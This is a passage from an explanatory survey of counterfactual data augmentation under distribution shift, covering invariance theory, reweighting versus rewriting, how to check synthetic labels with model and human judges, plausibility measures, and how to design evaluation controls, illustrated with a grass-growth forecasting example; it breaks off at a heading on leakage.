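Label-preserving cases add a different assumption, which is that some feature does not matter. A model that fully absorbs it has the property that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call *counterfactual invariance*. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the spurious feature Z had taken the value z, with all else unchanged. A predictor f has this property if changing Z alone never changes its output:

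f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

In one example from the literature, a model predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the model is not invariant to sentiment. Adding both versions to the training data with the same label pushes the model toward invariance.

Invariance can protect accuracy when the link between the spurious feature Z and the label changes. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time regardless of sentiment. A second model relies on sentiment, and is right 95% of the time when sentiment agrees with the label and 55% when it does not. If sentiment and label agree in 90% of the training reviews, the second model scores 91% and looks better. If agreement falls to 20% after deployment, it scores 63% while the first still scores 80%. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) argues more generally that if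 predictions are independent of Z among cases with the same label, the overall error rate depends only on the model's error rate for each label and how common each label is, not on the link between Z and the label.

Whether an invariant model has that independence depends on the causal direction between input and label. Predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review is *anti-causal* because the label comes first; the reviewer forms an opinion and then writes. Let Z be the film's genre. An invariant model uses only the parts of the text that genre does not affect. Among reviews with the same rating, those parts have the same distribution in every genre, so the guarantee applies.

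Predicting helpfulness from a review's text goes in the *causal* direction, because shoppers read the text and then vote. Suppose that book reviews tend to be more positive than clothing reviews, and that book buyers also vote more generously. The type of product is then a *confounder*, a common cause of sentiment and votes. In this case, an invariant model's predictions are independent of sentiment overall, but not necessarily among reviews with the same label.

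For this case, Veitch and colleagues need two more conditions. Sentiment must be purely spurious, meaning that once it is known, the parts of the text it affects provide no further information about votes. The effect of the remaining text must also add to the confounder's effect rather than depend on it. This second condition fails if, for example, book buyers reward long reviews and clothing buyers dislike them. The relation between length and votes then changes with the mix of products, and a model trained on one mix cannot learn the relation in another. If the link between sentiment and votes comes only from which reviews entered the dataset, the first condition is enough.

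Under these conditions, the invariant model that predicts best in the training data is also the best invariant model in the new data. A model that isn't invariant may still do better. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. An invariant model ignores that extra detail because enthusiasm caused it, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere.

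Causal direction also matters for methods that encourage invariance without edited examples. Veitch and colleagues penalised models for statistical dependence between predictions and sentiment. Penalising dependence within each label worked on anti-causal data, but penalising overall dependence made a model of product categories more sensitive to changes in sentiment. Training on edited pairs doesn't require choosing a penalty, because it enforces invariance one case at a time. It still requires someone who can make the right edits, and the conditions on the shift still apply.

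### Rewriting compared with reweighting

Giving more weight to existing records is a simpler way to break a spurious link. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization*, compare it with counterfactual augmentation for a model that diagnoses patients from clinical notes. Each note reflects the patient's condition Y and the writing style of the caregiver C. Hospitals direct patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so the model may learn to recognise the writer instead of the condition. Augmentation gives every patient a note in the style of each of the K caregivers and keeps the diagnosis. Reweighting gives each existing note the weight

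w = P(Y)P(C) / P(Y, C)

which makes unusual combinations count for more.

Suppose two caregivers write equally many notes, and half the patients have the condition. If 95% of patients see the caregiver who usually handles cases like theirs, a note with the usual combination of caregiver and condition has a weight of 0.53, and a note with an unusual combination has a weight of 10. Among 1,000 notes, the 50 unusual ones then have half the total weight, and the result is about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted notes. At 99%, the result is only about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted notes.

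Feder and colleagues compare upper limits on the error rate in a population where style and condition are unrelated. A classifier that is optimal there also has the smallest worst-case error, however the link between them changes. With N notes, each limit holds with probability at least 1 − η:

- reweighting: weighted training error + √(2d₂ log(1/η)/N) + d∞ log(1/η)/N
- augmentation: training error on the augmented data + √(log(1/η)/N) + D + λ

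In the standard theory of reweighting, d₂ is the average squared weight, about 5.3 in the 95% example, and d∞ is the largest weight, 10. (Feder and colleagues' printed formula for d₂ appears to invert the ratio, since its value would stay below 2 in this example however strong the link.) D is the average distance between the distribution of generated notes and the distribution of notes each caregiver would really have written. The last term, λ, depends on how well the best classifier does on generated and real notes. If the generated notes are exact, neither D nor λ is needed.

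With η = 0.05 and 1,000 notes, the reweighting limit is 21 percentage points above the training error, and the augmentation limit is 5.5 points above it if the rewriting is perfect. With 100,000 notes, these gaps shrink to 1.8 and 0.5 points, but D does not shrink. If imperfect rewriting adds 5 points and λ is small enough to ignore, augmentation still has the better limit with 1,000 notes but the worse one with 100,000. Rewriting is therefore most attractive when data are scarce and the spurious link is strong. Because these are upper limits, comparing them does not prove that augmentation has the lower error in any particular case.

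The result also depends on substantial assumptions. The link between caregiver and condition can change, but the frequency of each condition and the way it shows up in notes must stay the same. The developer must know who wrote each note, and the text must contain enough information to recover everything relevant to the diagnosis that style does not affect.

Producing the rewritten notes requires further assumptions. Other recorded data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, must account for the differences between different caregivers' patients. Suppose one caregiver mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always writes down the reading. A program that imitates this caregiver from the notes alone might insert false readings into other patients' notes. Each caregiver must also have written about every relevant kind of patient. Augmentation therefore needs overlap just as reweighting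 does, because neither method has examples to work from if a combination of caregiver and kind of patient never occurs.

One of Feder and colleagues' methods makes the transfer assumption explicitly. It represents notes as lists of numbers and finds a patient j who resembles patient i but later saw caregiver c. It then estimates the note that c would have written about patient i:

estimated note for i = earlier note for i + (later note for j − earlier note for j)

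This calculation is the same as the one for the two farms, with patients in place of farms. Feder and colleagues call its premise a "constant effect". They say the resulting cases should not count as "more data" in the usual sense, because they represent knowledge of how a caregiver affects a note.

### An editor who guesses the context

Even a careful editor can produce cases that fail to make a model invariant. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) attribute one such failure to guessing. A text often has several possible explanations, and an editor tends to base the change on the most likely one.

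In their example, the label is again whether a review is helpful, which depends only on its content, and the spurious feature is whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine out of ten reviewers are straightforward and write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. Half of all reviewers like the product.

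| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward (90%) | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic (10%) | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 reviews are positive in tone, 450 of them written by straightforward reviewers and 50 by sarcastic ones. An editor who sees a positive review will guess that the reviewer likes the product, and will be right 90% of the time. When asked to rewrite the review as if the reviewer disliked the product, the editor writes a negative review and keeps the label. The model learns from these pairs to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the counterfactual is a neutral review. The editor never writes one, so the model can still treat neutral reviews differently.

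Mouli and colleagues prove that this kind of editing does not guarantee invariance, but their review example depends on gaps in the training data. If the data include the neutral version of a review, an editor can infer that its author is sarcastic and likes the product, and can then correctly rewrite it in a positive tone. That rewrite connects neutral reviews to the others. Only 5% of reviews are neutral, so a small dataset is likely to have such gaps.

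Sampling from the possible contexts in proportion to their probability, or covering all the likely ones, fixes this. With sampling, about 50 of the 500 positive reviews would get a neutral counterpart. Human editors could receive suggested contexts along with each text. However, someone must first know that sarcastic reviewers exist and roughly how common they are, which may not be clear from the text alone.

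Mouli and colleagues' theorem is about label-preserving cases, but guessing at unrecorded conditions can also make label-changing ones wrong. For example, the records for a warm July week do not show whether the soil was moist or dry. An editor who always assumes it was moist will underestimate the damage from another rainless week on farms where it was dry.

### Augmentation as an intervention

Some label-preserving changes don't require a guess about the individual case. A rotated photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, however the original was produced. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) study changes that preserve the true outcome function f, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every permitted change g. They show that the augmented data have the same distribution as data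 from an experiment that intervenes on the process generating the inputs. Such an intervention can weaken the influence of a hidden confounder.

For example, suppose that y = 2x₁ + u, where u is a hidden cause with a variance of 1. A second feature, x₂ = u + e, has no effect on y but shares the hidden cause. The noise e is independent and also has a variance of 1. If x₁ is unrelated to u and e, a regression of y on both features gives x₂ a coefficient of 1/2, although its true effect is zero. Adding random noise to x₂ while keeping each y the same reduces this coefficient to 1/4 if the added noise has a variance of 2, and to 1/10 if it has a variance of 8. The coefficient on x₁ stays at 2.

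For linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that such augmentation never makes the estimate of the causal effect worse, and improves it only if it disturbs features that carry the confounder's influence. In the example, adding noise to an irrelevant third feature would have achieved nothing. Augmentation also makes predictions less accurate while the hidden cause behaves as it did in training, because x₂ then helps to predict y and the augmented model uses it less.

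This kind of augmentation requires less knowledge than a full counterfactual. A developer must know that a certain change does not affect the outcome, but need not work out what the individual record would have looked like under different circumstances. This augmentation cannot supply the missing drought week, because the outcome must change in that case.

### Conditions unlike any on record

None of these theorems covers conditions that differ in kind from everything in the training data. Šola and colleagues can predict outcomes for new combinations of values only if each value is within the range covered by the single-factor records. Akbar and colleagues' robustness claims apply to the range of inputs in the training data. Feder and colleagues' theorem covers the K caregivers whose notes are in the training set, so their successful tests on notes from other hospitals go beyond what it guarantees.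 Veitch and colleagues require the overall frequency of each label to stay the same, which it did not in the summer of 2018, when grass growth fell to near zero.

Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, assume that switching off a gene shifts a cell's hidden state by a fixed amount, and that the shifts from several genes add up. If the experiments are varied enough, a model can then predict the effect of any combination of the interventions it has seen, but not the effect of a gene that no experiment touched. In one of their examples, prediction fails even though switching off the untested gene has exactly the same effect as switching off two tested genes together, because nothing in the data connects the new gene to the shifts the model has learned. Outside knowledge about which genes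 resemble one another could provide that connection.

A dry week on a farm that has never had one is a new combination of farm and weather, so theorems of this kind could apply if their effects add up on some scale. A drought longer than any in the records is a different problem, because a formula that fits every recorded week can still give an impossible answer a little way beyond them. For example, under the additive assumption, if one dry month reduces growth by 50, two would reduce it by 100, and a farm that normally grows 90 would end up at −10.

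*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) notes that existing guarantees of extrapolation hold "in specific structural regimes", meaning that each depends on its own assumptions about how the data arise. For a drought worse than any on record, those assumptions must come from knowledge of how soil and grass respond when water runs out, perhaps from a physical model or an agronomist's estimate. We can't use the old records to check whether that knowledge is accurate for such a drought, because they don't include one.

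## Checking the generated cases: labels and plausibility

A generated case's label may differ from what would happen under its conditions, or the conditions themselves may be impossible. Wrong labels usually do more harm, because a wrong growth value for a possible week distorts the model's forecasts for similar weeks. A model rarely has to forecast an impossible week, so a mistake about one seldom matters.

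### Five ways to judge a label

There are five possible ways to judge whether a label is right. The table shows how each could be used to check the growth value of Farm B's synthetic dry week.

| Judge | How it would check the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | Compare the label with its own forecast | It has little data on drought |
| A separate model | Compare the label with another forecast | It may have learned from the same records |
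| Human annotators | Ask agronomists to estimate the growth | They are slow and see only the recorded features |
| A simulator | Run a physical model of soil water and grass | Its equations may not hold in a severe drought |
| A real outcome observed later | Wait for a dry week on Farm B | That week will differ in other ways too |

People are better judges of text and images than of tables. An agronomist looking at the synthetic week can only estimate the growth, because the record omits soil moisture.

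A simulator can label thousands of weeks under conditions that nobody has recorded. It can also track soil water from week to week, which the farm records cannot. But its equations were fitted to past measurements, so its errors are likely to be largest in extreme droughts, where measurements are scarce.

The synthetic case describes what would have happened on Farm B if a particular week of, say, 2015 had been dry. That week took place only once, so even a real dry week on the same farm would be a different case. Later outcomes are still a good check on the average label. If 200 synthetic dry weeks have an average growth of 40 and 200 comparable real ones average 20, the labels are too high. Real weeks used to correct the labels can't also be used to test the finished model.

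### When a model certifies its own training data

In explanation research, a counterfactual counts as valid if the model's output changes as intended, regardless of the true label. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to rewrite sentences so that their own classification of the sentence changes. The same model writes the edit and determines whether it worked, which is reasonable when the aim is to explain that model's behaviour. In forecasting, *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts an altered time series as valid if a fixed forecasting model's output enters a target range.

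If the model's outputs become training labels, the reasoning is circular. Suppose that a model f̂ has the smallest possible squared error on the real records, and that someone adds cases x′ labelled with its own predictions, f̂(x′). Retraining then looks for the model f that minimises

Σ (y − f(x))² over the real records + Σ (f̂(x′) − f(x′))² over the synthetic cases

The old model already minimises the first sum and makes the second zero, so it is still the best fit however many such cases the training set contains.

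Using the model only as a filter has a similar problem. Suppose the true growth in Farm B's dry week is 25 kg and the model predicts 75 kg. A filter that keeps only labels within 20 kg of the prediction would reject the correct label and accept a label of 81 kg. The remaining cases would repeat the model's mistake, because the filter would have removed those that could correct it.

A separate model avoids this circularity only if it has information that the first model lacks. Another model trained on the same farm records would have the same gap. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) allows any pre-trained model to supply the missing outcomes but treats them as approximations of the true ones.

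*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a more careful design for language models that grade responses. One model writes an altered response that should get the opposite grade. An auditor model, deliberately different from the one being trained, compares the original and altered responses in both orders, because a language model may favour whichever comes first. The pair enters the training set only if both verdicts match the original label.

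When a pair fails, the first model tries again, up to a set number of times. This saves cases but weakens the check. Suppose the first model can't make the right edit for some case, and the auditor wrongly accepts 16% of bad edits. Over five independent attempts, the chance that a bad edit gets through is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

### How many labels end up wrong

If all the real labels are correct, the share of wrong labels in a training set is the synthetic share multiplied by the error rate of the synthetic labels. For example, if half the training set is synthetic and 20% of the synthetic labels are wrong, 10% of all labels are wrong.

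The errors are concentrated among rare cases, because synthetic cases are added mostly where real ones are scarce. For example, if a dataset has 5,000 real cases, 250 of them rare, and 5,000 synthetic cases, all of them rare, then about 95% of its rare cases are synthetic.

| | Real | Synthetic | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 4,750 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Rare weeks | 250 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 19% |
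| Whole training set | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

Nearly one label in five is wrong for the weeks the synthetic cases are meant to help with. A test on ordinary weeks would probably miss this. If 19% of the 30 records behind a drought forecast have growth values 40 kg too high, the forecast will be 7.6 kg too high.

### How far language models agree with people

Researchers have mostly compared judges on text, where people can supply a reference. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five language models edit news stories, film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the correct label would change. For the sentence pairs, the label states whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Fifteen models then labelled the edited texts, and 90 native English speakers labelled a sample of them. The comparison used the flip rate, the share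 of edits after which the label y′ differs from the original label y:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[y′ₖ ≠ yₖ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Even the best judges' flip rates differed from the human rates by almost 23 percentage points on average.

Judges tended to count too many film-review edits as successful and too few sentence-pair edits. For example, in one part of the study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, counted 86% of its own film-review edits as successful, while people counted 62%. On sentence pairs, it counted 67% and people counted 100%.

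The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and had not been trained on the dataset. They were the closest match to people about twice as often as they were the furthest away. Judges that were also from a different family but had been trained on the dataset were the closest match only about half as often as they were the furthest away, although they were generally the most accurate on the unedited texts. Accuracy on unedited texts is therefore a poor guide to choosing a judge for edited ones.

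A model judge could find the same flip rate as people and still be wrong about individual cases. If each found that 60% of edits worked, they could agree on as few as 20% of the cases.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, 0.55 means agreement on about 78% of cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators who accepted every edited sentence pair.

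Some edited texts have no correct label. In one example, a language model was prompted to turn a baseball report into a business story. It wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and that his team had ended a losing streak in the stock market. A judge model first identified the text as a sports story, but its final label was business. Discarding such a case is safer than choosing either label.

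*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports better results from a strict acceptance rule. Crowd workers had edited reviews to change the opinion of the food or the service, and five other workers had labelled each version. Two language-model judges then checked 529 of these edits, including 89 that had failed to change the label according to a majority of the five workers. The rule rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the successful ones, partly because they weren't fluent or changed the meaning in other ways. Of the accepted edits, 94% had the right label, up from 83% before filtering.

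The error rate after such a filter depends on the error rate before it. In the example of 10,000 cases, a filter with the same rates would keep 160 of the 1,000 wrong labels and 2,000 of the 4,000 right ones. The error rate among synthetic cases would fall from 20% to about 7%. If half the synthetic labels had been wrong, about 24% of those kept would be wrong.

A weak judge can do little better than chance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one language model wrote pairs of replies, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each reply separately. It judged both replies correctly in 38% of the 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44% and got both wrong in 18%. Random guessing would give 25%, 50% and 25%.

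Cases meant to keep their original label need checking too. For *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer read 100 edits that a language-model judge had accepted. The original label was still right for 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs. The mistakes were subtle, such as a sentence that no longer clearly contradicted the other in its pair. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 12%.

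Some bad edits are easy to detect without a judge. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, studied edits in six languages and found that the most prominent error was copying the original text. A program can find exact copies by comparing each edit with its original. If a copy has a new label, the training set contains the same text with two labels.

Most of these judges are small or older open models, so the best current models may agree with people more often. Better judges would help little with the grass data, because its records lack the information needed to judge the labels. Better auditing may not improve predictions either. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that audit quality was a poor predictor of how useful synthetic text was in African languages with little data.

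### Measures of plausibility

Plausibility is easier to measure than label correctness because most plausibility measures use only the features. In the formulas below, x is the original record, x′ is the altered copy, and d is the distance between two records, with each feature measured in standard deviations.

- *Distance to the nearest real case* is the smallest value of d(x′, xᵢ) over all real records xᵢ.
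- *Local density* compares the case's average distance to its k nearest real records with those records' average distance to their own k nearest neighbours. A ratio well above 1 means that the case lies in a gap or outside the data.
- *Number of features changed* is Σⱼ 1[|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| > τ], where τ is a small tolerance.
- *Diversity* is the average distance between pairs of generated cases, d(x′ₐ, x′ᵦ). Low diversity means that the cases are near-copies of one another.
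- *Domain rules* exclude impossible cases, such as negative rainfall or more sunshine than a clear sky allows.

Researchers often combine these. For a time series with T steps, Voets and colleagues add the size of the change to the share of steps changed:

‖x′ − x‖ + (1/T) Σₜ 1[|xₜ − x′ₜ| > τ]

Both terms compare the altered series only with its original. A small change can still produce an unrealistic series, and Voets and colleagues note that their method does not explicitly keep cases within the distribution of the data.

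Text needs different measures. Researchers commonly assess fluency by *perplexity*, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | earlier words))

A fluent sentence can still have the wrong label. For example, "The service was excellent" is fluent even if it is labeled negative.

Small edits are also less likely to have the intended effect. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, edits made in English and then translated changed a classifier's output more often than edits made directly in the other language. But they were on average 15% less similar to the original texts, partly because of the translation.

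### Why closeness conflicts with coverage

Most of these measures give better scores to cases that resemble past data, but the added cases are meant to cover conditions that past data lack. The three candidate weeks below use the invented numbers from the farm example, with standard deviations of 2°C for temperature, 12 mm for rainfall and 3.5 for solar radiation. The distances use only these three features and compare each candidate with the real weeks on the two farms.

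| Candidate week for Farm B | Temperature (°C) | Rainfall (mm) | Solar radiation | Distance to the nearest real week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA's synthetic week | 16.4 | 0 | 24 | 0.35 |
| Very sunny week with heavy rain | 16.4 | 25 | 24 | 2.1 |
| Severe drought week | 23.0 | 0 | 26 | 3.0 |

A cutoff of 2.5 would keep the sunny week with heavy rain, which is unlikely to occur, and reject the severe drought. A local-density filter would also tend to reject the drought by mistake, because few real records lie near it. Scoring cases by how few features they change would also disfavor the drought, which changes all three. A domain rule that limits sunshine in very wet weeks would reject the sunny week with heavy rain and keep the drought. Such rules can help because they describe how the features go together and don't require examples of the extreme.

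*Filtering with Confidence* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in generated text. Strict filters leave safe cases that vary little, while permissive filters may let in wrong labels or factual errors.

Generated data can score as very similar to real data on measures that compare whole datasets, even if it contains no extremes. Suppose a generator reproduces the distribution of daily temperatures perfectly except that it never produces the hottest 1% of days. The *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, would be only 0.01. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measures that assess the extremes directly.

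### Heat extremes checked against a longer record

One way to ease this conflict is to train a generator on a short record and judge its output against a much longer one. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1,000-year climate simulation in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*. They set aside 660 years for testing, chose 36 consecutive years at random from the rest, and trained a generator on those. They repeated the procedure six times with different 36-year periods. Short records often miss rare heat, since 36 years have only about a 30% chance of including a once-in-a-century heatwave.

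Their generator, DeepX-GAN, produces 30-day sequences of summer temperature maps for the Middle East and North Africa. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes artificial data and another learns to tell them from real data. DeepX-GAN also uses information about which places tend to be extremely hot at the same time. For two places i and j, this is the probability

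χᵢⱼ = P(extreme heat at i | extreme heat at j)

The generator can therefore learn what heat is possible in one place from heat in another, much as CFA gives Farm B the weather of Farm A.

The first check compared *return levels*, the temperatures that the region's average exceeds once in a given number of years. DeepX-GAN produced higher temperatures than any in its training record, and its return levels stayed close to those of the withheld years even for events expected once in several centuries. A similar generator without the information on joint extremes overestimated temperatures for events rarer than once in 120 years, by more the rarer the event. A standard statistical curve fitted to the 36 years gave very uncertain estimates for such rare events.

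The second check was on the size of heatwaves. In the 660 withheld years, no connected hot area covered more than about 19% of the region. The simpler generator produced larger ones, but DeepX-GAN stayed within that limit. Its heatwaves had a wider range of intensities than those in the training record, but no wider than those in the withheld years. DeepX-GAN was also more accurate than the simpler generator at reproducing which places became extremely hot together.

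Under this test, a heatwave can be far from anything in the training data and still count as plausible. The evidence is weaker for the rarest events, because 660 years contain only about two events as severe as those expected once in 300 years.

Both the training and test years come from a simulated preindustrial climate with no warming trend. The experiment therefore shows that DeepX-GAN can fill in extremes that a short record missed by chance, but not that it can predict the extremes of a changed climate. Liu and colleagues trained separate versions on simulations of future climates, and another on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2014, for which no 660-year reference exists.

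DeepX-GAN's maps are not counterfactual cases, and they don't include an outcome such as grass growth. Anyone using them to train the grass model would still need a way to label them.

### Sales data with a known counterfactual

Real data almost never include the true counterfactual, but researchers can create one by adding an artificial event to real records. In *CEPAE*, Garriga, Sanz and colleagues (2026) took daily sales from the Rossmann store chain and applied an invented promotion to half the stores. The promotion multiplied sales by 1.1 on the first day, 1.2 on the second and 1.3 on every later day for three weeks. A store with real sales of 100 on the fifth day would therefore have had 130 with the promotion. Because the researchers set the effect themselves, they know each store's sales exactly, both with and without the promotion.

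Garriga and colleagues compared three neural networks that follow Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction. Each one compresses a store's sales into a set of numbers that should represent everything the promotion does not explain, then reconstructs the sales with the promotion added or removed. Their own network, CEPAE, penalises the spread of these numbers, which makes them less likely to also contain information about the promotion.

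They scored the results against the true counterfactual and with several checks that do not need it. For *effectiveness*, a classifier predicts from the generated series whether there was a promotion. For *added variations*, they raise or lower sales on a few days, independently of the promotion. The same change should appear in the counterfactual, so the ideal score is 1. The table shows the scores for adding a promotion to stores that did not have one.

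| Network | Effectiveness (ideal: 1) | Added variations, total (ideal: 1) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | 0.996 | 0.04 | 0.105 |
| CAAE | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.065 |
| CEPAE | 0.992 | 0.75 | 0.056 |

All three networks had nearly perfect effectiveness, but CVAE's error was almost twice CEPAE's. CVAE's error was also slightly higher than that of an ordinary forecast (0.101), which used only earlier sales and whether the store had a promotion. CVAE's series looked like those of stores with a promotion but had lost much of what was particular to the individual store. The added-variations check detected this loss without using the true answer. CVAE's average bias was only 0.011, so comparing average sales would have missed most of the problem.

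This kind of test can show that a method recovers a known effect, but the researchers choose that effect. Here the promotion multiplied every store's sales by the same factors, so the transfer assumption held by design. Multiplying each store's sales by those factors would have given perfect labels. Real promotions probably work better in some stores than in others.

Whether a store received the promotion was also unrelated to its earlier sales. Garriga and colleagues tested a dependent event in a fully artificial dataset, where they made the event more likely when a series was already rising. CEPAE's error for adding the event was 0.088, compared with 0.066 when the event was random, and CAAE did not train well enough to give usable results.

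A similar test for grass growth could start with real data from ordinary weeks and add an invented drought effect. Researchers could make the effect additive in one version, multiplicative in another and dependent on an unrecorded soil type in a third. They could then measure each labelling rule's errors when its assumption is wrong.

### Errors that every check can miss

Farm B's synthetic week could pass all the usual checks with a growth label of 40. Its weather is close to a real week's, only rainfall and sunshine have changed, and it breaks no physical rule. A separate model trained mostly on clay farms might predict similar growth, and an agronomist who saw only the recorded features might find the label reasonable. The label would still be too high if sandy soil made the drought worse on Farm B, or if the week followed two dry months. The checks would miss this error because the recorded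 features don't include soil type or earlier rainfall.

A set of cases can also mislead a model even when each case is correct. Suppose half of a farm's rare summer weeks are wet and half are dry, but 90% of the synthetic ones are dry. If the model's inputs don't indicate whether the coming week will be wet or dry, for instance because the rainfall forecast is missing, the model will give the dry weeks too much weight and predict too little growth.

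## How to test whether accuracy improves under shift

Counterfactual cases can be correct and plausible and still make predictions worse, so the decisive check is accuracy on real records from the changed conditions. A reported gain depends heavily on how researchers set up that comparison, and some common set-ups make a useless method look effective.

### Replacing real cases or adding to them

*Substitution* replaces some real cases with synthetic ones, while *addition* adds synthetic cases to the full record. Suppose a grass model trained on every real week has an average error of 20 kg in a drought. The error rises to 26 kg when a researcher removes the rare weeks, then falls to 22 kg when synthetic weeks replace them. The synthetic weeks evidently make up for part of the loss, which would matter to a hospital that cannot share its patients' records. But someone advising farmers already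 has the real weeks and wants to know whether adding the synthetic ones would bring the error below 20 kg or raise it, perhaps to 21 kg.

In *Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS*, Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the original training series with altered copies and training on both. They tested a model of electricity use on 13 unusual series, many of which jump to a higher level partway through. They divided the model's forecast error by the error of a naive forecast. The median ratio was 6.5 after training on the original series, 2.2 after training only on altered copies with a jump, and 2.8 after training on both. Replacement did better here, probably because the model no longer had to fit ordinary series. They did not score the retrained models on ordinary series, where a model trained only on jumps may do badly.

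### What to compare against

Testing augmentation requires two controls, the same model without augmentation and the same model trained with extra copies of real cases, because adding cases changes the balance of the training set as well as its content. Suppose a model forecasts growth in a drought week by averaging the 30 nearest records, which are one dry week with a growth of 20 kg and 29 ordinary weeks with a growth of 80 kg. The forecast is 78 kg. Adding five exact copies of the dry week would replace five of the ordinary weeks and lower the forecast to 68 kg. If the true growth is 20 kg, the error falls from 58 kg to 48 kg without any new information. Synthetic cases that reduced the error to 47 kg would beat no augmentation by 11 kg, but copying by only 1 kg.

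Copying rare records is the simplest form of oversampling. More generally, a size-matched control adds the same number of cases as the counterfactual method, but produces them another way. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) doubled their training set in three ways: with duplicates of under-represented images, ordinary distortions such as cropping and rotation, and counterfactual X-rays.

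The control also needs as much tuning as the new method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared plain training with eight algorithms designed to work in new *domains*, such as sketches when the training images are photographs. With equal tuning, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average across seven datasets. Weak comparisons are still common. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveyed work on probes (small models that take a language model's internal activity as input) and found that 61% of the papers left out strong supervised baselines.

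Real data bought for the same money is a more demanding control. If an edited case costs €2 and a new real case from the changed conditions costs €5, the test should compare 1,000 edits with 400 real cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) similarly notes that when researchers reserve labelled cases from the new setting for tuning, using those cases for training often gives better results. If the changed conditions are a drought that hasn't happened yet, no real records of it exist, but the money might pay for records from a drier region or for soil-moisture sensors.

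### Where the test cases come from

A random split does not test accuracy under shift. If 5% of the records are from drought weeks, about 5% of both the training set and the test set will be too. A gain on such a test may be worth having, but it is not evidence that accuracy improves when conditions change.

Testing on a later period, as Temraz and colleagues did with the 2018 drought, is closest to how people use forecasts. The weakness of their test is that it covers only one event. Testing in another place or on another source, such as a new hospital, is easier to repeat. But the relation between features and outcome often differs there, so the model may fail in ways that training on altered copies of the old records could not fix.

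Another test is to edit each test item and compare the model's predictions on the original and edited versions. Suppose that changing the sentiment of 200 reviews, which should not affect the predictions, alters 60 of them before augmentation and 20 afterwards. The model now relies on sentiment in 10% of cases instead of 30%, but its accuracy on real reviews may not have improved. If the same program edited the training and test items, the model may only have learned to handle that program's edits. Xing and colleagues guarded against this by using one image generator for training and a separately trained one for testing.

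The gain also depends on how strong the shift is. Of the two review models from the discussion of invariance, the one that relies on sentiment loses accuracy as sentiment and label agree less often, while the other does not.

| Test reviews in which sentiment agrees with the label | Model that relies on sentiment | Model that ignores it | Gain from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 91% | 80% | −11 points |
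| 50% | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| 10% | 59% | 80% | +21 points |

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that detect fluid around the lungs. The models' reliance on the patient's sex became clearly visible only on test images that reversed the usual link between sex and fluid. Reversed test sets are good for detecting reliance on a spurious feature, but a 21-point gain on one does not predict how much users will gain, because real-world links weaken more often than they reverse. Testing at several strengths of shift is more informative, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) does with a series of increasingly large shifts.

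### Leakage

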